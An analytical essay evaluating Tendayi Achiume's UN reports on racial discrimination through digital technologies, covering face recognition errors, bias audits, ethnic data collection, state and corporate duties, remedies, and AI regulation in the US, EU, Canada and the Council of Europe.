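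The alternative to software is often a human official, who may be worse. People recognise faces of their own race better than others, and the Federation cites evidence that current systems outperform the typical person. Human decisions are also harder to audit. In Stanford Law School's *A Square Peg, a Round Hole, and the Future of Antidiscrimination Law*, an account of a conference on AI, the law professor Julian Nyarko explains that a language model can treat a person's name as a proxy for a set of social and economic associations, even without being instructed to consider race. An auditor can test for this by giving the model the same job application a thousand times under different names, but can't run that test on a recruiter, who would soon notice the repetition.

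Such a test finds bias but doesn't remove it, and Nyarko adds that audits cannot settle what fairness should mean in every context. Still, a company that knows the size of a disparity can try to reduce it and then run the test again. Achiume gives too little credit to this advantage over trying to retrain several hundred officials.

### What engineers do not decide

In her reply, already in part II, Achiume accepts that engineering quality matters and needs scrutiny, but says it does not settle whether to build a system or whom to use it on. In their study of face recognition, the US National Academies similarly distinguish the frequency of errors, which depends on design, from the consequences, which depend on use.

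From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mainly in shops in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. The company relied on poor photographs and did not teach staff that the alerts could be wrong. Employees followed, searched and expelled innocent customers, and one of those they searched was an 11-year-old girl. A better algorithm would have reduced the false alerts, but Rite Aid would still have concentrated the surveillance on the same neighbourhoods.

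Police have made comparable mistakes. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false face recognition matches, mostly of black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police ran a search with a grainy picture of a partly hidden face and steered the crime victim towards identifying him. Nine is small compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York's police alone made with the technology in five years, but it includes only the cases that came to light.

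Customers also don't always install the improvements. Britain's Police National Database was still using a 2020 version of its matching software in December 2025, although the supplier had released several updates, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. A government-commissioned test of the old version had just produced worrying results on bias. Grother's slides on progress up to 2026 list the use of old algorithms as a risk.

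And sometimes accuracy is the problem. A camera that picks out Uighurs does more harm the better it works.

The first premise holds if "never neutral" means that every such system involves choices about who bears the errors. The stronger claim, that technology typically makes racial inequality worse, remains unproven. The premise about profit also holds, with some support from NIST researchers, who wrote in 2019 that developers entered NIST's tests mainly to reduce false negatives overall. The researchers planned to report results in a way that would push developers towards equal false positive rates. Companies respond to what buyers and testers measure, so their incentives can change. Markets were concentrated and access was unequal in this period, but neither fact shows that a given system discriminates. The link between a company's workforce and its products needs better evidence than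 Achiume gives.

### Why she rejects colour-blindness

A colour-blind approach ignores race and treats everyone the same, even where groups start from different positions. Achiume wants states to reject it when they regulate technology. One reason is the problem of proxies, which the hospital algorithm illustrates. Another is that a ban on considering race can defeat affirmative action, for example when hiring software is not allowed to take race into account.

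Thakur (2026) gives an example from social media in *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'*. Facebook's automated tools treated hate speech the same way whether its targets were white or black, although the abuse of people of colour was more severe.

Her most practical reason is that nobody can find an unequal effect without knowing who belongs to which group. NIST could compare error rates only because its photographs came with a record of race or country of birth. Achiume therefore urges states to collect and publish data broken down by group, including combinations such as race with sex or disability. Separate averages for race, sex and age would have hidden how badly the top system in NIST's 2025 results performed on older West African women.

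She attaches safeguards to this request. People should state their own ethnicity instead of having an official assign it, and they should take part in decisions about the data. States should protect privacy, be open about what they collect and answer for how they use it. She praises Britain's Race Disparity Audit, a government review of differences between ethnic groups.

### The case for equal treatment and against ethnic records

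Defenders of colour-blindness argue that a white patient and a black patient who are equally ill have the same claim to a nurse's time, and that neither should gain or lose because of the average condition of a group. They also object that racial categories are crude, especially for people of mixed descent, and that a state that keeps using them may harden the divisions it wants to remove.

The hospital algorithm case supports this side more than Achiume allows. Researchers needed racial data to discover the bias, but the improved models did not use that data. Many people who believe in equal treatment could accept using race to audit an algorithm but not to make its decisions. This would not entirely satisfy Achiume, because the Convention sometimes requires special measures for disadvantaged groups.

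A separate objection is that ethnic records can be dangerous, and history supports it. Population registers helped the German occupiers of the Netherlands find Jews, and in 1994 killers in Rwanda used identity cards, which stated the holder's ethnicity, to identify victims. Privacy rules prevent such abuse only as long as governments follow them.

Achiume's example of the London police's gang database supports both sides of the argument over collecting ethnic data. Black people made up 78% of those on the database but, by the police's own figures, 27% of those responsible for serious youth violence. Critics could not have made that comparison without ethnic data. But the police also shared the database with job centres and housing associations, so a record of suspicion could count against a young black man at a job interview. Anonymous statistics are much safer than named files, but auditing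 a welfare system usually means linking ethnicity to individual decisions for at least a short time. Achiume does not say who should keep the linked data or when they should destroy it.

### American and European rules in 2026

American lawyers call an unjustified unequal effect "disparate impact". In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules against it. In Stanford Law School's account of the conference, the Stanford professor Ralph Richard Banks says the doctrine is still law because an executive order cannot abolish it. Banks expects the doctrine to become more important because AI systems have no intent to discriminate and seldom use race openly. For now, victims can expect little help from federal agencies and depend more on private lawsuits, where a statute allows them.

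The Supreme Court has moved in the same direction on voting. In Thakur's view, its April 2026 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* made it nearly impossible to challenge electoral maps that weaken minority voters. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that plaintiffs would now have to prove a racial motive. The case concerned voting maps, so it does not abolish disparate impact claims over jobs or housing, but it takes American law further from Achiume's reading of the Convention.

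In Europe, the dispute is about collecting ethnic data. Achiume wrote in 2020 that some EU countries prohibited collecting the ethnic data needed to find discrimination, and she called on them to reform. She did not name them, and national rules may have changed since. In France, the best-known case, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not be based on ethnic origin or race. EU data protection law is less strict, since it restricts the use of data on ethnic origin but makes exceptions, including one for statistics with safeguards.

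Achiume says that such prohibitions bar states from meeting their duty to combat discrimination. This is too strong, because a state without ethnic records can still compare results by country of birth, as NIST does, or test a system with different names. These methods work fairly well for recent immigrants but much less well for minorities who have lived in a country for generations, such as many Roma, whose birthplaces and often surnames are the same as everyone else's.

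## Binding duties for states and companies

Achiume lists many things that states "must" do about digital discrimination, including reforming the rules on ethnic data. Some are duties that states accepted when they joined the Convention, and others are her own proposals. She uses "must" for both, so a government that wants to know what it is legally bound to do has to separate them.

States' duties are mainly in Articles 2 and 6. Article 2 forbids states to practise racial discrimination and requires them to make every national and local public body comply. States must also review their policies, and change or repeal laws that create or perpetuate racial discrimination. Article 6 entitles everyone within a state's jurisdiction to effective protection and remedies through its courts and other institutions, including the right to seek "just and adequate reparation" for damage. Neither article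 mentions technology, but a welfare office has the same duties whether a clerk or a program makes its decisions.

Article 2 also requires states to end racial discrimination by "any persons, group or organization". This clause is the firmest legal basis for regulating companies, yet Achiume does not quote it in the 2020 report. She relies instead on UN committees' interpretations of the treaties, which carry less authority than the treaty text.

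### What she asks states to add

Achiume's central proposal is that public authorities should have to assess a system's likely effects on racial equality before adopting it. She wants people from the groups concerned to help design and run the system, and authorities to use only systems that outsiders can audit. She adds that a government may sometimes have to ban a technology until the risk of harm is "sufficiently mitigated".

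The Convention prescribes none of these measures, but some follow from it more easily than others. The duty to review policies supports both assessments and audits, because a government can hardly review the effects of software that nobody has examined or can examine. A ban is harder to derive because, although states must stop a system that discriminates, neither the Convention nor Achiume specifies how large the risk must be before they have to stop one that might.

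The duty to share design goes furthest beyond the treaty and is the least developed. Public authorities often buy finished software, which leaves little for minority representatives to design. Achiume worried that minorities would get a "token member" with no part in decisions, according to *Tackling Racial Discrimination Related to Emerging Digital Technology*, a campaign group's account of the debate in the Human Rights Council (Brusco, 2020). Achiume does not explain who would choose the representatives or whether they could veto a purchase.

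Achiume's 2021 border report is tougher. She asks for an immediate moratorium on buying, selling, transferring and using surveillance technology until safeguards exist, such as independent oversight and strict privacy laws. Her recommendation does not define "surveillance technology". Read literally, it would stop the use of ordinary security cameras at every border post, which is probably more than she meant.

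She also makes demands of two bodies that are not states, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) and the International Organization for Migration. She says both should refuse any border technology that "cannot be shown" to meet equality requirements, which would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use it. She also wants both bodies to give refugees and migrants a way to hold them directly accountable. This would fill a gap, because neither body can join the Convention and their legal immunities usually keep refugees from suing them in national courts.

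### Ethics codes and the problem of proof

By 2020 many large technology companies had published principles for ethical AI. In her 2020 report, Achiume calls reliance on companies to regulate themselves "a mistake, and an abdication of State responsibility". Her main reason is that when profit conflicts with the rights of a group that has little buying power, directors will tend to put their duties to shareholders first. She also cites research which found that ethical commitments have little measurable effect on how engineers write software unless someone in the workplace is accountable for them. Companies still get good publicity just for mentioning human rights.

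The hospital algorithm partly supports Achiume's case for binding duties. Its manufacturer acted after outside researchers with rare access to a hospital's data had found the bias. It then worked with them to remove most of the measured bias, though no law required it to, so companies do sometimes act voluntarily.

Victims seldom have access to a system's data and code. Achiume points out that contracts and intellectual property law can keep these hidden, and that sometimes even the programmers can't explain a result. A person who suspects discrimination must still meet a heavy burden of proof in court, while the company has few if any legal duties to show that its system is fair. Ashwini K.P. (2024), her successor as Special Rapporteur, adds in *Contemporary forms of racism, racial discrimination, xenophobia and related intolerance* that automated decisions often lack the evidence of intentions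 and reasons that human decision-makers often leave.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than complexity. An investigator can discover that a program rejects one group more often without understanding its inner workings, but needs the program's results and a record of who belongs to which group. Many systems change only when the developer releases a new version, though Ashwini K.P. writes that AI algorithms are "constantly updating themselves" once they are exposed to data, which would make any test go out of date quickly. Evidence of intention also matters less under the Convention, because its definition of racial discrimination covers effects.

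Courts can also shift the burden of proof. In 1989 the European Court of Justice ruled on equal pay at Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer where women earned less on average and the pay system was so opaque that employees could not tell why. The court held that the employer had to prove the system did not discriminate. EU law has had a similar rule for race since 2000, which applies once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination. Achiume does not discuss this approach in the 2020 report, although it answers her complaint better than a general call for transparency.

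Claimants still have to obtain those first facts. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability law that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Five kinds of remedy

Achiume wants states to provide five forms of remedy, which she takes from a 2005 UN General Assembly resolution. If the hospital algorithm wrongly passed over a patient, restitution would mean giving her the place she should have had in the programme. Compensation would be money for the damage to her health and any lost income. Rehabilitation would include medical and psychological care, and legal or social services. Satisfaction might involve the hospital disclosing what happened, accepting responsibility and disciplining those at fault. A guarantee of non-repetition would be a lasting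 reform, such as permanent outside oversight of the software.

The resolution is not binding, and the human rights violations it covers are "gross" ones, which plainly include the detention of Uighurs but not a badly targeted job advertisement. Article 6 requires adequate reparation for racial discrimination, but a court could find that one or two of the five forms of reparation were enough.

Australia provided several of these remedies after robo-debt. The government repaid money it had wrongly collected and paid compensation to settle a class action, and a Royal Commission publicly established what officials had done. The claimants won these remedies because the debts had no proper basis in welfare law, so they did not have to prove any racial effect, which would have been difficult on the evidence in Achiume's report. When a system is unlawful for everyone, ordinary law may help minorities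 sooner than discrimination law.

### The seven companies in paragraph 68

In the last paragraph of the 2020 report, Achiume names seven companies as examples, including Microsoft, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba. She says they have "an important role to play" in providing all five remedies to people who suffer discrimination through their products. This is the hardest step in her argument, because she accepts that human rights law directly binds only states.

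Achiume relies partly on states to bind companies. International law already requires states to ensure remedies for discrimination by private actors, so they have to pass laws that companies must obey and that victims can use in court. Companies become bound by these duties country by country, as each state passes such laws.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies more directly. They give every company a responsibility to respect human rights through due diligence. A company should assess its actual and potential effects on human rights, act on the findings, track the results and tell the public what it has done. B-Tech, a UN project that applies the principles to digital technology, extends this to the earliest design stage and to the data sets behind a product. A company should also help repair harm it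 has caused or contributed to. If a customer caused the harm and the company is connected to it only through the sale, the company need not provide a remedy itself.

The word "responsibility" is deliberate, because the Guiding Principles expressly create no new obligations in international law. A company that ignores them breaks the law only if national law makes that illegal. Paragraph 68 is therefore an appeal, and Achiume's mild wording suggests she knew this.

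Achiume's choice of companies is weaker than the route. She names the seven "super platforms" that she listed earlier because of their market value. Reparation depends on having done harm, which a high market value does not show. She gives detailed examples of discrimination on Facebook, but none that involves a product from Apple, Tencent or Alibaba. Epic Systems, whose appointment software she criticises by name, is not on the list.

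The United States has already applied national law to Facebook. In 2022 its parent company, Meta, settled a housing case with the US Justice Department. Meta paid a penalty of about 115,000 dollars, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and dropped one of its targeting tools. It also agreed to reduce racial differences in who saw housing advertisements, with an outside reviewer and court supervision until June 2026. This agreement was a legally binding guarantee of non-repetition, but it did not compensate the people who had missed the advertisements, who would have been hard to identify.

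### San Francisco and Canada

Achiume praised several laws and proposals as models. The first was San Francisco's May 2019 ban on face recognition by city departments. Companies and individuals could still use the technology (Fortune, 2019). The city also exempted its airport and port and let the police use footage from private cameras, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*.

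The city has since loosened the rules around the ban. In March 2024, voters approved a measure that lets the police use surveillance technology for up to a year before the Board of Supervisors acts, according to a San Francisco Board of Supervisors ordinance. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Office of the City Administrator, 2025) found that 31 technologies already in use in 2019 still had no approved plan for their use. In July 2026, the Board was considering a provision that would reduce oversight further (Bultman, *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*, 2026). By November, *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) described a city that had reversed direction.

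None of these changes clearly repeals the face recognition ban. But the 2024 measure shows that a local majority can undo local protections, and the people police watch most may be outvoted. This example makes Achiume's case for binding human rights law stronger than it was when she praised the city.

Canada's model has lasted better. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before putting a system into use. The requirements get stricter as the likely impact rises, and can include outside review and a final decision by a human. This is close to what Achiume wants, but the directive is an internal government policy. It does not apply to companies or to provincial and city police, and it does not by itself give victims a right to sue.

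A bill that would have set binding controls on high-risk AI and covered companies was still a draft when Ashwini K.P. wrote about it in 2024. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

### The Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Achiume called its 2020 recommendation on algorithms "laudable" as a step towards compulsory impact assessments, but the recommendation was only advice to governments.

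In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI and human rights. States that join must assess risks to human rights, provide remedies, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. For private companies, each state may either apply the treaty's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. A government can join without giving companies the specific duties that Achiume wants.

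The treaty may also have no legal force yet. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026. The EU had ratified in May, but its ratification counts only towards the total of five because it is not a member. Albania, Georgia and Iceland were among the members that had signed without ratifying.

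### EU law on due diligence and AI

In 2020 the European Commission had just pledged a law on corporate due diligence, which Achiume called promising if it could ensure real enforcement. The EU adopted the law in 2024 and began to weaken it within a year. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to limit the law to companies with more than 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros in turnover, with duties starting in July 2029. They also dropped a common EU rule on companies' liability to victims.

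The law would probably still cover the largest American platforms because of their sales in Europe. But even in its original form, it was a poor fit for Achiume's examples. It deals mainly with a company's own operations and its suppliers, and covers little of what customers do with a product, so a firm that sells face recognition to the police would not generally have to check whom the police use it on.

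The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, fits Achiume's demands better, matching several of them. It bans some uses and requires many public bodies to assess how high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before using them. It also allows developers, under strict conditions, to process data on ethnicity to find and correct bias. But the Act falls short on participation, because it does not oblige public bodies to design systems together with the groups affected.

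Ashwini K.P. welcomed the Act but objected to its exceptions for policing, immigration and borders, where she and Achiume had found some of the worst discrimination. The AI components of the EU's large migration databases, for instance, do not have to comply until the end of 2030. The ban on software that infers race from biometric data has an exception for law enforcement, the field of Achiume's most serious example, cameras that pick out Uighurs. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them to December 2027, so they may not apply yet.

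### The response in 2020

When the Human Rights Council debated the report on 15 July 2020, speakers generally agreed that design should take account of racial equality, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Begins Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur*. Brusco reports that the African Group argued that corporations, especially in the global North, should bear responsibility for human rights. The EU asked what the first priority should be, and Achiume named indirect and structural discrimination. China, speaking for a group of countries, talked about the pandemic's toll on minorities.

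According to one remark in UN Geneva's summary, most of the giant companies were based in developed countries, which opposed binding international rules on corporations. The Council had set up a group to draft a treaty with such rules in 2014, but the group had not finished. The United States, home to five of the seven companies in paragraph 68, had left the Council in 2018 and did not speak.

Amnesty International's *Joint civil society statement* (2020), published with Access Now, the AI Now Institute and others on the day of the debate, went further and called for outright bans on technologies with significant racially discriminatory effects. It named face recognition, emotion recognition and "so-called predictive analytics". The last category is far too wide, because it would include the hospital algorithm even after it was repaired.

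The statement also strengthened the wording of paragraph 68. Achiume gave companies a "role", but the signatories wrote that companies involved in discrimination "are obligated" to provide adequate compensation. This was not her finding, though it may be a good rule. Not all the signatories were independent judges of the report. One had sent Achiume evidence, another had published a study she quoted, and a third had hosted one of her expert meetings.

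### What her successor kept and added

Ashwini K.P. returned to the subject in 2024 because, in her view, governments had done too little in the four years since. She quotes Achiume's claim that technology is never neutral, and she keeps the five remedies, the compulsory checks and the rejection of colour-blindness. (A slip in her conclusions credits the earlier report with calling for a "colour-blind" approach.)

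She extends the analysis to generative AI, schools and autonomous weapons. One of her examples is the British government's attempt to replace school-leaving exams during the pandemic. An algorithm adjusted teachers' predicted grades to match each school's past results. It lowered the scores of 40% of students, many of them at schools in poorer areas, and raised the scores of a disproportionate number of students at private schools. The government abandoned the adjustment after protests. The example shows how a school's past results can lower a good student's grade, though she gives no figures by race.

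Some of her recommendations fill gaps in Achiume's. She recommends that tests for bias have thresholds, set in advance, for how large a disparity is acceptable, although she proposes no numbers. She also recommends that people be able to appeal to a human and that regular audits continue after a system goes into use. Other recommendations are softer than Achiume's. She says states should "consider" prohibiting systems with unacceptable risks, and her recommendations to companies do not include paying reparations.

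### Her doubts about human rights law

Achiume did not think these duties would be enough. She wrote in 2020 that human rights law would "by no means be a panacea". That July, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, she said at the New York University event that the human rights framework was itself deeply implicated in colonialism and slavery, and that powerful institutions, including the UN, were often "ground zero" for systemic racism.

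In her 2021 essay on borders, Achiume argues that enforcing human rights law alone can only mitigate unjust structures, because it leaves in place the economic and political forces that produce them. She thinks states would have to remake the international law of borders to abolish racial borders. That conclusion depends on her broader theory of borders, which many people who accept the 2020 report will reject. A government can, for example, audit its welfare software without deciding whether border control is unjust.

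Achiume writes that mitigation through tighter limits on companies, governments and international agencies would save migrants' lives, and that the value of this is "far from trivial". She also rejects the idea that people who see deep flaws in the law should walk away and build something separate. She told Stanford Law School, "We can't afford to cede global policymaking spaces if what we care about is ..."
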